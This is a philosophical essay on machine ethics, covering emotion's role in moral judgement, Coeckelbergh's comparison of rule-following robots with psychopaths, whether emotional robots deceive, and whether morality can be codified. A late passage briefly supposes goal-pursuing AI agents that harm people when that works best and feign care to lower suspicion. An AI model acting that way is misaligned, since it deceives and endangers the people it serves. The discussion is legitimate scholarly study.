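# Morality, rules and emotion: can machines without feelings make moral judgements?

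## The question and the terms it needs

Machine ethics studies whether machines can have moral capacities, which ones they ought to have, and what would follow if they had them. One of its central disputes is about what emotion contributes to moral thought and action, which philosophers have argued about since Plato, as Mackenzie (2010) notes in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*. If morality requires emotion, a machine that feels nothing cannot be fully moral, however well it behaves. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh drew a conclusion of this kind in 2010, when he compared a robot with moral rules and no emotions to a psychopath.

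A hypothetical household robot minds a family's children for ten years and never hits one. When somebody asks it whether it is all right to hit a child for fun, its speaker produces the sentence "No, that is wrong". It is difficult to say whether the robot has judged anything.

The record alone cannot settle this, because very different machines could produce the same record. In one robot, an engineer has limited the arm's force and stored the sentence as a canned reply. In another, the software represents the child, predicts the pain and applies a general principle against hurting people for amusement, and this computation produces both the sentence and the restraint. We can also imagine a third robot that does all this and is appalled at the idea of hurting the child. The same problem arises with people. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, recalls Kant's prudent merchant, who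 deals honestly, as duty requires, but only because honesty is good for business.

### Acting, judging and being an agent

People often treat three questions as one. Can a machine act in line with morality, that is, do what morality requires, whatever the cause? Can it make a moral judgement, that is, take something to be right or wrong and not merely produce a sentence to that effect? And is it a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does?

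Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The robot with the capped arm acts in line with morality but makes no moral judgement. A man who is sure he ought to visit his dying aunt but stays at home has made a moral judgement and not acted on it. A four-year-old can think it wrong of her brother to hit the dog, but her parents do not hold her responsible as they would an adult, so she can make moral judgements before she is a full moral agent.

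The psychologists Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, similarly separate moral behaviour from moral judgement. They argue that the two involve different underlying processes, and warn that conclusions about one may not hold for the other. They also distinguish several kinds of judgement, including quickly evaluating something as bad, deciding that an act was wrong, and blaming a person, which is more complicated and builds on the other two. A machine might be able to make some of these judgements but not others.

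Whether a machine can itself be harmed or wronged is a separate question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a question of moral status, which it distinguishes from moral agency. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status but is not a moral agent.

Much of the literature sorts machines by a scheme from the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*:

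- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences. A digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is one.
- An *explicit ethical agent* picks out the ethically relevant information in a situation, applies general principles to it and works out a resolution when they conflict, much as a chess program represents the board and computes a move.
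- A *full ethical agent* also has features such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (the property of having states that are about something). Normal adults are the standard example.

The robot with the capped arm is an implicit ethical agent, and the robot that computes from a principle is an explicit one. Moor holds that explicit agents act from ethics and not merely according to it. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan give the example of an explicit agent in a self-driving car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewer because that maximises total happiness. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version today. The example leaves open whether such a car takes anything to be wrong. Misselhorn puts explicit agents somewhere between the prudent merchant and the person who acts from duty, since they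 have no will and no inclinations that could pull against the moral law. Moor was more guarded in an earlier version of his essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), where he wrote that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them, and that it may sometimes differ from an implicit agent only in degree.

Moor does not list emotion among the features of a full ethical agent, but he does count the lack of it as an obstacle, because a robot without empathy would sometimes overlook what people need. He suggests that a database of human needs and their outward signs might compensate. The robot would then infer people's emotions without having any itself. Whether that would be enough depends on what emotions are and what they do in moral life.

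### What an emotion is made of

Emotions have several parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates with the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous. Her heart rate and blood pressure go up, and she has an unpleasant feeling. Her eyelids rise and her jaw drops in an expression of fear. She has a tendency to flee, and her attention fixes on the bear.

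Suppose a robot meets the bear on the same path. Its camera feeds a classifier that labels the bear a threat. The controller diverts power to the motors and turns every sensor towards the animal, the eyes on the robot's display widen, and the robot backs away. The robot has an appraisal, an expression, a tendency to act and something loosely like a bodily change, but we need not suppose that it feels afraid. A *functional emotion* is a state like this, which has some of the effects of an emotion, such as steering attention or choice, whether or not the person or machine in that state feels anything. A *felt emotion* is one that the person or machine consciously experiences. *Affect* is the general word for emotions, moods and feelings of pleasure or displeasure.

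Theorists disagree about whether the robot is afraid because they disagree about which of the parts is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their answers into three traditions. The first defines emotions as distinctive conscious experiences, so a robot without experience has no fear. William James, the best-known modern member of that tradition, thought that fear is the awareness of one's own bodily reactions to danger, which seems to require a body as well. The second defines an emotion by how it evaluates the world, partly because people can justify emotions in a way they can't justify sensations such as the taste of chocolate. A man can defend his anger, for example, by pointing to an insulting tone of voice. The third identifies emotions with states that motivate behaviour. On an evaluative or motivational theory there is at least a case for calling the robot afraid,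 though a critic may still deny that a classifier's label is an evaluation. Ordinary usage does not settle the question, since people speak naturally of someone's unconscious fear of failing in life.

### Experience and access

The word "conscious" also covers two ideas, which Ned Block (1994) distinguishes in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience, such as what it is like to have a pain or to hear a sound from the left. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state has *access consciousness* if its content is ready to be used as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. Block gives speech the least weight of these three uses so that chimpanzees can qualify.

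Each can occur without the other, at least in thought. In a later version of the paper, *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street for some time. She experienced the noise all along, but it became available to her reasoning only at noon. Block illustrates the opposite case with an imagined robot that is computationally identical to a person but whose silicon brain supports no experience. He thinks such a robot is conceptually possible, but grants that this is very controversial.

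Block's main target was a mistake in reasoning that is easy to repeat about emotion. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly what is there. They do not use this information to plan or act. Block points out that they lack access as well as experience, so the missing access alone may explain their trouble. It is therefore a mistake to infer from their case that experience makes information usable. Guilt presents the same problem. Someone who feels no guilt probably also lacks its functions, such as holding a past wrong in attention and prompting repair. If she behaves badly, her behaviour alone will not show whether the cause is the missing feeling or the missing functions.

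An engineer could in principle trace whether the content "hitting a child for fun is wrong" reaches the parts of the household robot's system that plan and speak. Tracing that flow of information would not obviously show whether there is anything it is like to be the robot.

### Five roles for emotion

The statement "morality needs emotion" combines several claims. O'Leary's *Reason and Emotion in the Moral Life* divides the field's questions about reason and emotion into moral motivation, judgement and development. Noticing that a situation calls for moral thought and answering for what one has done are two further roles that deserve separate treatment, because a being might fail at them while doing well at the rest.

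*Learning morality.* A young girl hits her brother, he cries, and his distress upsets her. After this happens many times, she treats hitting as a different kind of offence from leaving her shoes in the hall. Perhaps children need such feelings to acquire moral concepts. Even if they do, it's still an open question whether adults need the feelings after they have learned the concepts, and whether a machine could learn the same concepts in another way.

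*Noticing what matters.* At a dinner, somebody tells a joke about divorce and one guest goes quiet. A friend feels a twinge on her behalf and changes the subject. Another friend, who has the same principles about kindness, doesn't see that they apply. Mackenzie finds this role for emotion in Aristotle, for whom virtue includes correctly perceiving the morally salient features of a situation, an ability that draws on emotion as well as reason. Moor proposes a database of human needs to fill the same role without feeling.

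A passer-by sees a man kick a dog and is revolted. On one view, her revulsion is her judgement that the kick was wrong, or an essential part of it. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgements consist in emotions or depend on them, while rationalists hold that reason can in principle make them without emotion. A weaker claim than the first is that the revulsion only causes the judgement. It might also only accompany the judgement or follow from it. Malle and Robbins list all these possibilities as positions still under consideration in psychology.

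Emotion could move people to act on a moral judgement while contributing nothing to the judgement itself, as Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* observes. Suppose a woman finds a wallet full of cash and knows she should return it. She may do so because she thinks of how guilty she would feel if she kept it. Judgement and motivation are harder to separate under motivational internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) argues that if internalism is correct, emotion must be present to ground the behavioural dispositions that moral thought involves.

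*Answering for what was done.* A driver injures a cyclist. The insurer pays, but the cyclist still wants to know that the driver is sorry. Remorse and apology are among the ordinary ways wrongdoers soften criticism from others. This practice is hard to apply to machines. Moor proposes that people could hold a robot causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it, which may prevent the next accident but does not amount to remorse.

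Different emotions may fill different roles. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, sorts them into families: contempt, anger and disgust at others; shame, embarrassment and guilt about oneself; compassion for those who suffer; and gratitude and elevation at the good that others do. A being that was quick to anger but incapable of guilt would readily condemn other people but be poor at taking responsibility for its own actions.

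### Which evidence bears on which role

Philosophical argument bears most directly on whether a moral judgement must contain a feeling, and on what someone must be like for blame to make sense. These questions are partly about what the concepts require, so experiments alone cannot answer them. Argument is a much weaker guide to how children learn right from wrong, or why people return lost wallets.

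Patients with damaged or unusual emotions provide evidence on several of emotion's roles, but what they show depends on when the loss occurred. A person injured at forty learned morality with her emotions intact. If she still judges as others do, that suggests people can continue to make moral judgements with less emotion, but not that she could have learned to make them without it. A condition that began in early childhood can provide evidence about learning, but any later failure to notice, judge or act might result from disrupted learning. Block's difficulty applies in both cases, because a patient usually loses some of the feeling together with some of its function.

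Experimenters can also alter a healthy person's emotional state and then ask for a moral verdict. This tests whether emotion influences judgement at that moment. The volunteers acquired their moral concepts years earlier, so the method reveals little about emotion's role in learning them. If disgust made their verdicts somewhat harsher, that would show that emotion influences moral judgement, but not that it is necessary. Emotion Researcher criticises the wide gap between what the standard methods can show and what researchers want to infer from them.

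When engineers build machines with emotion-like mechanisms, they test whether a functional emotion can direct attention and drive choice. Success would be evidence about how a machine can notice things and be moved to act, but it would leave open whether the machine feels anything, and so whether felt emotion adds something further.

Good answers to moral questions from a machine without feelings would suggest that at least some moral knowledge can be learned without feeling. They are weaker evidence of judgement, as the household robot's canned reply illustrates. Studies of how people react to machines matter most for answering for one's actions. They can establish whether an injured person accepts a robot's apology, but not whether the robot had any remorse to express.

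## Coeckelbergh's argument about rules, emotions and appearances

Coeckelbergh's comparison with psychopaths comes from *Moral Appearances* (2010), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*. He argues that a robot that only followed moral rules would be dangerous because it would have no emotions. He also argues that robots might one day learn to appear emotional, and that people could then include them in moral life with fewer worries than one might expect. These two views are not obviously compatible.

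### The steps of the argument

The case against moral robots has five steps:

1. Morality depends on emotions.
2. A being has emotions only if it has consciousness, mental states and feelings.
3. Current robots have none of these.
4. So current robots have no emotions, and engineers could at most program them to follow rules.
5. A robot that only followed rules would lack full moral agency, and would therefore be dangerous.

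Coeckelbergh calls such a machine a "psychopathic" robot. He then makes a case for a different kind of robot:

6. In the future, robots might learn to create the appearance of having emotions and of being fully moral.
7. Human morality relies on such appearances too, since nobody can inspect another person's mind.
8. So drawing such robots into our social and moral world is less of a problem than it first seems.

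He calls a robot of this kind *quasi-moral*, because it would only appear to have emotions and full moral agency.

Suppose the household robot has a rule to switch off the bedroom light at eight, and the younger child's hamster died this afternoon. At eight she is still crying, and the robot switches off the light. It has followed its rule, but most adults would have seen that this evening was different. A programmer could add an exception for dead pets, but next week the child might have a fever or a nightmare. Coeckelbergh cites Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008) on the difficulties of turning morality into rules for a computer. He thinks emotions help people tell morally different cases apart, so even an army should not want psychopathic robots. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (Coeckelbergh, 2012) repeats the warning that autonomous military robots would lack true moral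 capacity and be a great moral threat unless they were "emotional". Of the five roles emotion might have, the argument therefore depends most on noticing what matters and on making the judgement itself.

### What he takes from Nussbaum and Kant

Coeckelbergh's claim that morality depends on emotions relies on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), that emotions are more like "forms of judgment" than surges of feeling that get in the way of thought. On her view, when a father is afraid for his daughter in hospital, his fear is a judgement that she matters enormously to how his own life goes, and that he cannot control what happens to her. Emotions are therefore a way of acknowledging that we are vulnerable and not self-sufficient. Nussbaum adapts this analysis from the ancient Stoics, but rejects their view that people are better off without emotions.

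This makes the second step of the argument harder to defend, since on an evaluative theory like Nussbaum's a robot might count as afraid for a child without feeling anything. The theory does still support Coeckelbergh's claim that current robots have no emotions, but mainly because nothing is at stake for them, not because they feel nothing. On Nussbaum's view, the judgement involved in fear concerns the person's own flourishing. The father's life will be much worse if his daughter dies, but it's hard to see what the robot would lose.

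Coeckelbergh does not think that emotional reasoning replaces rules. A nurse who feels for a distressed patient can still take account of the law and the hospital's policies. Coeckelbergh objects only to a robot that has rules and nothing else.

His other qualification concerns Kant, whose ethics many people regard as the clearest example of morality by rules. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to act on. Coeckelbergh thinks this is at best a rule about making rules, because it asks people to take the moral point of view when they set their own rules. A man thinking of borrowing money on a false promise can use it to test his policy, but he still has to describe honestly what he is doing and imagine a world in which everybody did the same. Coeckelbergh argues this leaves a lot of room for imagination and emotion. A rationalist could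 accept this and reply that moral judgement can leave room for emotion without needing it.

### Other minds and virtual responsibility

Coeckelbergh developed his view of appearances before he made the comparison with psychopaths. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) criticises what he calls the standard account of responsibility. On that account, someone is morally responsible only if she chooses freely and knows right from wrong, and both require consciousness. He objects that nobody can check whether a machine meets these conditions. Even if a robot committed mass murder, people could not hold it responsible on the standard account without proof that it had a mind. Philosophers have not even agreed on how to justify the belief that other people are conscious, a difficulty known as the *problem of other minds*.

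Yet people blame and forgive each other every day without solving this problem. Coeckelbergh gives the example of a murder trial in which the defendant's responsibility is in doubt. People at the trial cannot observe whether he had free will at the moment of the killing. They can only reconstruct the scene, consider how he appears to them, and imagine themselves in his position and the victim's. Pet owners similarly treat a dog as if it had a will and thoughts.

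He therefore proposes that we ascribe *virtual agency* and *virtual responsibility* to a being based on how it appears to us, and in proportion to that appearance. He compares this with the theatre, where the audience does not ask whether a good actor really has the character's desires. We can likewise stay agnostic about what goes on inside the machine.

Coeckelbergh thought in 2009 that no existing robot looked like a free moral agent, and that until one did, people should blame users and designers for any harm. He did not intend his argument to excuse manufacturers. Even if a robot did look like a free moral agent, he thought it should receive only virtual blame and punishment. For example, its designers might make it look unhappy when its owner scolds it. He doubted that virtual punishment would do society much good.

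His description of how people behave has some support. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) quotes Thellman and Ziemke as saying that people tend to predict and explain what robots do in terms of mental states without reflecting on whether those states are real. Thellman and Ziemke add that they know of no evidence that beliefs about whether the states are real affect people's ability to predict behaviour. But blame may work differently from prediction. For example, I can predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants my queen, without resenting the program when it takes the piece.

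Coeckelbergh has extended the approach from agency to moral status. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, part of his 2010 paper on robot rights, he considers how a robot appears in its relations with people rather than what it is in itself. Coeckelbergh (2014) returns to the question of whether robots are "mere machines" or deserve moral standing.

In his 2009 paper, Coeckelbergh adds moral sensitivity and moral imagination to the usual conditions for responsibility, and requires only that a machine appear to have these capacities. Emotion is not one of the conditions. In 2010 he combined this view with the claim that morality depends on emotions, which robots lack. This claim makes a robot's moral capacity depend on what is inside it, which he had said in 2009 people should disregard.

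### Whether emotional robots deceive people

A quasi-moral robot would show emotions that, as far as anyone knows, it did not have. Many people would call that deception. In *Artificial Companions* (2011), Coeckelbergh sympathised with this worry but thought that its assumptions were hard to justify. He examines them in detail in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, where he argues that people who make the objection rely on three conditions for emotional communication:

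- The other being does not intend to deceive us.
- Its emotions are real.
- It does not pretend to be a kind of thing that it is not.

Coeckelbergh accepts the condition about intentions. He thinks people have to presume good intentions to live together, even if the presumption is sometimes an illusion. But current robots cannot break this condition, because only a conscious being can intend anything. Their designers can intend to deceive, though he thinks most just want people to accept the robot and communicate with it naturally. He adds that deception is not always wrong, since nobody objects to showing young children films in which bears and rabbits talk. He objects to using a robot in elderly care to reduce human contact, but he does not think the problem is that the robot intends to deceive.

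Coeckelbergh is more sceptical about the demand for real emotions. If "real" means that emotions originate in a living body, then robots' emotions are not real, but neither are those of characters in films and games, and people happily respond to them. If it means that emotions must express an inner self, then human emotions may not be real either. He argues that the ideal of expressing one's true self is modern and Romantic, and that Buddhist, Taoist and Confucian thinkers do without such a self.

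These replies work better for entertainment than for morality. Someone watching a cartoon knows that the rabbit isn't sad and doesn't rely on its being sad, but an injured cyclist who accepts a driver's apology does rely on the driver's being sorry. She can care about this without believing in a deep inner self, as long as she distinguishes being sorry from pretending to be.

The condition about pretence comes from a stricter view. Coeckelbergh quotes Robert and Linda Sparrow, who think that people who feel loved by a care robot are deluded, and that we have a duty to see the world as it is. Coeckelbergh replies, following the philosophical tradition of phenomenology, that we know reality only as it appears to us. A robot can appear as a machine to an engineer in a laboratory and as a companion to an old man at home. Coeckelbergh sees no obvious reason to put either appearance first, and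 he thinks that experts who tell the old man his experience is an illusion risk being paternalistic.

Coeckelbergh suggests that we ask for appropriate emotions instead of authentic ones. People and robots would have to learn which responses suit which situations. A service robot might need only a friendly face, while a more personal robot would have to seem to feel more deeply. He presents this as speculation and says he does not know whether such a change in values would be good. For now, he advises that designers who want people to trust their robots should avoid building ones that people experience as deceptive.

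### Why appearing moral may not be enough

Psychopaths are often good at appearing moral. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, points out that psychopaths can fake empathy to get what they want, and the first item on the standard checklist for psychopathy is glibness or superficial charm. If appearing moral is enough, it is unclear why calling robots psychopathic was a criticism.

A charming psychopath is more like Coeckelbergh's quasi-moral robot than his psychopathic one. Both the charmer and the quasi-moral robot display emotions they don't have, whereas the psychopathic robot follows rules and need not seem to feel anything. Nerantzi suspects that people fear AIs and psychopaths partly because both can fake moral emotions, which is very similar to what Coeckelbergh recommends that robots learn to do.

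Coeckelbergh argues that psychopathic robots would be dangerous because they would lack full moral agency. But quasi-moral robots would lack it too, so they should be dangerous for the same reason. They might even be more dangerous, because people would trust them.

Coeckelbergh could answer that he claims only quasi-morality for these robots. That would make his conclusions consistent, since a robot might lack full moral agency and still be acceptable. But then the lack of full moral agency cannot be what makes the psychopathic robot unacceptable, and he needs another explanation.

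I think his best reply is to distinguish what emotions feel like from what they do. One robot in the bedroom with the crying child might put a sad face on its display and still switch off the light at eight. Another might notice that she is crying, connect this with the hamster, leave the light on and stay with her. A sad face might fool a visitor for an evening, but a robot could hardly appear fully moral for years, among different people and in unforeseen situations, unless it could respond as the second robot does. Coeckelbergh's emphasis on learning fits this reading. He mentions Kismet, a robot that Cynthia Breazeal developed and in a sense "raised" at MIT, as an early example of a machine that learns from social interaction, although he thinks such machines do not approach human moral and emotional learning. On this reading, the psychopathic robot would be dangerous because it cannot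 tell when its rules fit a situation badly, and a quasi-moral robot would be safer because it had learned to tell.

This reply attributes the robot's greater safety to functional emotions. If a robot without feelings can have those, it can do more than follow rules, and Coeckelbergh has to give up the fourth step of his case against moral robots. His first step also becomes weaker, because morality might depend on what emotions do without requiring the feeling itself, at least for noticing what matters.

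The reply also doesn't deal with every psychopath. Nerantzi describes "subclinical" psychopaths, who lack empathy and remorse but think strategically, lead relatively normal lives and often succeed in white-collar jobs. Someone like this might behave well for decades, then do serious harm on the one occasion when it benefited them and nobody was watching. A long record of appearing moral offers much less protection against patient psychopaths than against clumsy ones.

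The machines that Nerantzi compares with psychopaths also differ from Coeckelbergh's. Hers are AI agents that pursue an assigned goal by whatever means work best, which is dangerous because harming someone may work best. A robot that only follows rules has no such goal and so no reason to cheat. It does harm when its rules don't fit the case, as with the bedroom light. Teaching this robot to respond to distress might remove much of the danger, but a goal-pursuing agent that learned to look caring might only make its victims less suspicious. Nerantzi also stresses that the comparison with psychopaths is not literal. Psychopaths are conscious people who could in principle feel guilt, whereas she attributes AI's absence of moral emotions to a more basic lack of sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

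### When an appearance is evidence of a feeling

Coeckelbergh can still say that we can judge other people only by appearances, and that to be consistent we should judge robots the same way. He compares this reasoning to the argument from marginal cases in animal ethics. According to that argument, anyone who grants moral status to babies, who cannot reason, cannot deny it to animals merely because they cannot reason.

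The main objection is that people treat appearances as evidence of something else. When a widow weeps at her husband's funeral, her friends take the tears as a sign of grief. If they later learn that she poisoned him and practised crying in front of a mirror, they will conclude that they were wrong about her. Coeckelbergh could reply that they have only replaced one appearance with another, since they learned about the poison from a receipt or a confession. Though the receipt or confession is also an appearance, her friends learned from it that she had not been grieving. He grants in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. It is hard to explain why unless the more adequate ones come closer to what happened, including what went on in the defendant's mind.

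Probability theory helps to show why a robot's tears are different. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely we are to see it if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let F be the hypothesis that someone feels grief and A the appearance of grief. Then:

odds of F after seeing A = odds of F before × P(A if F is true) / P(A if F is false)

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 80% of grieving widows weep at the funeral and only 4% of widows who are not grieving do. The fraction is 80/4, or 20. If the friends began with even odds that the widow was grieving, her tears raise the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Suppose instead that a company builds a robot that will weep at funerals whether or not it feels anything. Both probabilities are 100%, so the fraction is 1 and the tears do not change the odds. For a practised human faker, the fraction is somewhere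 between 1 and 20.

This shows only that a display of emotion may be very weak evidence of feeling when designers have deliberately produced it, not that the robot feels nothing. The display may still be good evidence of functional emotions, because a robot that responded aptly to many unfamiliar kinds of distress would have to be detecting distress somehow. That may be all that matters for the child who needs the light left on, but it is not enough for the cyclist.

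We also have much stronger reason to attribute feelings to people than to robots. The traditional argument from analogy is that my pain makes me wince, so when you wince you are probably in pain. Its weakness is that I generalise from a single case, and I might be an exception. An essay in Commonweal suggests a repair. I know that changes in my brain change my experience, for example when too much wine makes me woozy, and there is no evidence that neurons follow special laws in my head. If neural processes produce my experience, they should produce yours too. This argument depends on our having the same kind of brain, so by itself it doesn't support the claim that a robot with a silicon processor has feelings. We can therefore consistently treat a neighbour's tears as better evidence of feeling than a robot's.

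Coeckelbergh seems to rely on similar knowledge himself. He says that current robots lack consciousness and feelings, but also that it is unclear how anyone could establish whether a robot has them. His confidence about current robots cannot come from their appearance alone, since engineers can easily give a machine a sad face. Presumably it comes from knowing how engineers build them. But if that knowledge counts against today's robots, it should also count when a later robot looks more convincing. If he were instead agnostic about all robots, he could no longer claim that current ones have no emotions, and his case against them depends on that claim.

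A machine's behaviour might still be evidence of feeling. Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, agrees that we have no direct and incontrovertible evidence of any mind but our own, but defends a framework in which an AI's behaviour can be evidence of its mental states. The strength of that evidence may depend on whether anyone designed the machine to produce the behaviour. If a company sells a household robot with a grief setting, we would expect the robot to look sad after a child in the family dies. If nobody had built or trained the robot to show grief and it began to avoid the dead child's room, its behaviour would be much harder to explain.

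## Whether morality can be written down as rules

Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that a robot without emotions could at most follow rules, and that following rules is not enough for morality. Philosophers were debating whether it is enough long before robots existed. They call morality *codifiable* if somebody could write down its requirements as a finite set of rules that can be applied without further moral judgement. A machine with those rules could then do everything morality requires without feeling anything. If morality isn't codifiable, it requires something more than rules, but that might not be emotion.

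### Rules that conflict

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws in Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

The ranking doesn't settle every conflict. In the story, a man casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. A danger near the pool could destroy the robot, and because it was expensive, its makers had strengthened the law of self-protection. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong law balance, and the robot keeps running in a circle.

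Wallach and Allen, whose *Moral Machines* Coeckelbergh cites, raise two practical problems with such rules. When rules conflict, programmers can add an overriding principle, but they have to choose it by intuition, which may differ between people even within one culture. Applying rules also requires a great deal of information. Even a robot that only has to avoid harm, rather than maximise happiness, must predict consequences. For example, whether a second glass of wine will harm an old man depends on his medication, how much he has already drunk and whether he is about to use the stairs. Wallach and Allen grant that people find this hard too.

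It is also hard to say in advance which information matters. Misselhorn imagines a car that will not start if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. A woman who has had a couple of drinks at home runs to this car to escape her violent partner. The rule is sensible, but its author did not foresee a case like hers. This is an example of the philosophical *frame problem*. Any new piece of information might bear on anything else an agent believes, so it is hard to write general rules for what to ignore. Misselhorn does not think the problem rules out moral principles for machines, since principles might still cover part of morality.

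### A care robot and a question about a dead husband

Suppose a care robot looks after a woman with dementia called Mrs Ellis, whose husband Tom died six years ago. One afternoon she asks the robot where he is. Its programmers have given it two rules:

1. Do not lie.
2. Do not cause needless distress.

If the robot tells her that Tom is dead, she will hear it as news and weep. If it tells her that he is at the shops, it lies. The word "needless" is already a problem, because the robot cannot apply it without some way of deciding which truths are worth the pain they cause. The programmers add a priority:

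3. When rules 1 and 2 conflict, follow rule 1.

The robot tells her the truth. She weeps, forgets within twenty minutes and asks again, and by bedtime she has learned of her husband's death five times. The programmers could reverse the priority. But then the robot would also tell her that the lump her doctor found is nothing to worry about, on a morning when she is clear-headed enough to decide about treatment. They write an exception instead:

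4. Rule 2 comes first if she will not remember the answer.

A week later Mrs Ellis finds the order of service from Tom's funeral. "He's dead, isn't he?" she asks. "Please tell me the truth." She won't remember this answer either, but a lie now seems much worse than the story about the shops. So the programmers add an exception to the exception:

5. Tell her the truth anyway if she sincerely wants to know it.

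Nearly everyone who asks a question seems to want the answer. The robot now has to tell whether Mrs Ellis is asking for the truth or for comfort, and she may use the same words for both.

A good carer might avoid the choice by saying "You're missing Tom. What was he like?", and the programmers could make this rule 6. It works on most afternoons. But one evening Mrs Ellis has her coat on and is going out into the snow to look for him. On another, she notices that the robot keeps changing the subject and becomes frightened that it is hiding something. Then her daughter mentions that Mrs Ellis once made her promise never to lie to her, whatever happened. Somebody has to decide whether that promise covers an illness Mrs Ellis had never experienced when she asked her daughter to make it.

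The length of the list may not matter much in itself. If the right answer depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and with thirty there are more than a billion. But many combinations would share an answer, and a computer can store far more rules than a nurse could learn.

However, more memory doesn't help with words such as "needless" and "sincerely". Each new rule contains a term that takes moral judgement to apply, even though the rules were meant to make such judgement unnecessary. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, makes this point about moral principles. Applying them requires knowing what counts as a harm, how large it is, and when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. He thinks people learn this from long experience, because the principles do not contain it.

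### McDowell and Dancy against codes

Better programmers might have written better rules for Mrs Ellis, but the philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no amount of care in drafting would be enough. He describes a kind person as someone who is reliably sensitive to what situations require, which takes more than gentleness. Sometimes an action will upset one person but another has a right to it, and a kind person can tell that the right is what matters. McDowell thinks that however subtle and thoughtful the people who wrote a moral code were, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because no formula could have captured their view in the first place.

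One of McDowell's examples is someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She may care about several things that evening, but she sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters. A fixed ranking of her concerns would make her choice easy to explain, but McDowell denies that anyone could write one in advance that covers every situation.

McDowell argues that moral judgement can be rational without a formula, although many people suspect that judgement without a rule must be arbitrary. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000. The pupil then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, thinking he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the teacher's rule and his own. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because they share a sense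 of what counts as doing the same thing. If this shared sense is good enough for arithmetic, moral judgement can rely on it too.

This argument removes one reason for thinking that morality must have a code, but it doesn't prove that morality has none. It applies equally to adding 2, which is easy to write down as a rule and which a pocket calculator can do. To show that morality is different, McDowell relies mainly on how implausible a complete code looks, and on Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Mrs Ellis's case supports him, but it doesn't show that every draft would fail, because only a few were tried.

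Jonathan Dancy is the leading defender of *moral particularism*, which PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* describes as the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. He thinks the exceptions multiply because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. For example, the pleasure a game gives people is usually a reason to play it, but if the game is tormenting a classmate, the players' pleasure makes it worse.

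An earlier philosopher, W. D. Ross, took a more moderate view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross accepted principles about *prima facie* duties, which more important duties can outweigh, but did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Dancy doubts even the principles about *prima facie* duties. He thinks the fact that an answer to Mrs Ellis is a lie may sometimes not count against it at all, whereas Ross thinks it always does.

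The difference matters to an engineer. A simple program could score each possible answer by adding up its features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is 1 if the answer has a certain feature, such as being a lie, and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the weight of that feature. Ross's view allows the weights to vary in size, as long as the weight for lying is always negative. If Dancy is right, that weight can also be zero or positive, depending on the other features of the case.

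### What defenders of principles reply

Particularists also appeal to history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that brilliant philosophers have long searched for true moral principles without finding any that won wide agreement. This is weak evidence against such principles, since particularism has not won wide agreement either.

In *Principled Ethics*, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend principles. They argue that a reason can change direction from case to case and still follow a principle, because the principle can include the conditions under which the reason changes. For example, pleasure might count in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in somebody's suffering. In the formula, the weights would depend on the other features, but it might be possible to write down how. *A Matter of Principle* (Schroeder 2007) reviews the book together with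 Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles*.

Particularists also have trouble explaining why some features matter much more often than others. If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, then a person's pain and the colour of her shoelaces seem to have the same status, yet a robot's designers would certainly want it to check for pain first. Some particularists answer that pain is a *default* reason, which counts unless something interferes. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from others are implausible or do not solve the problem.

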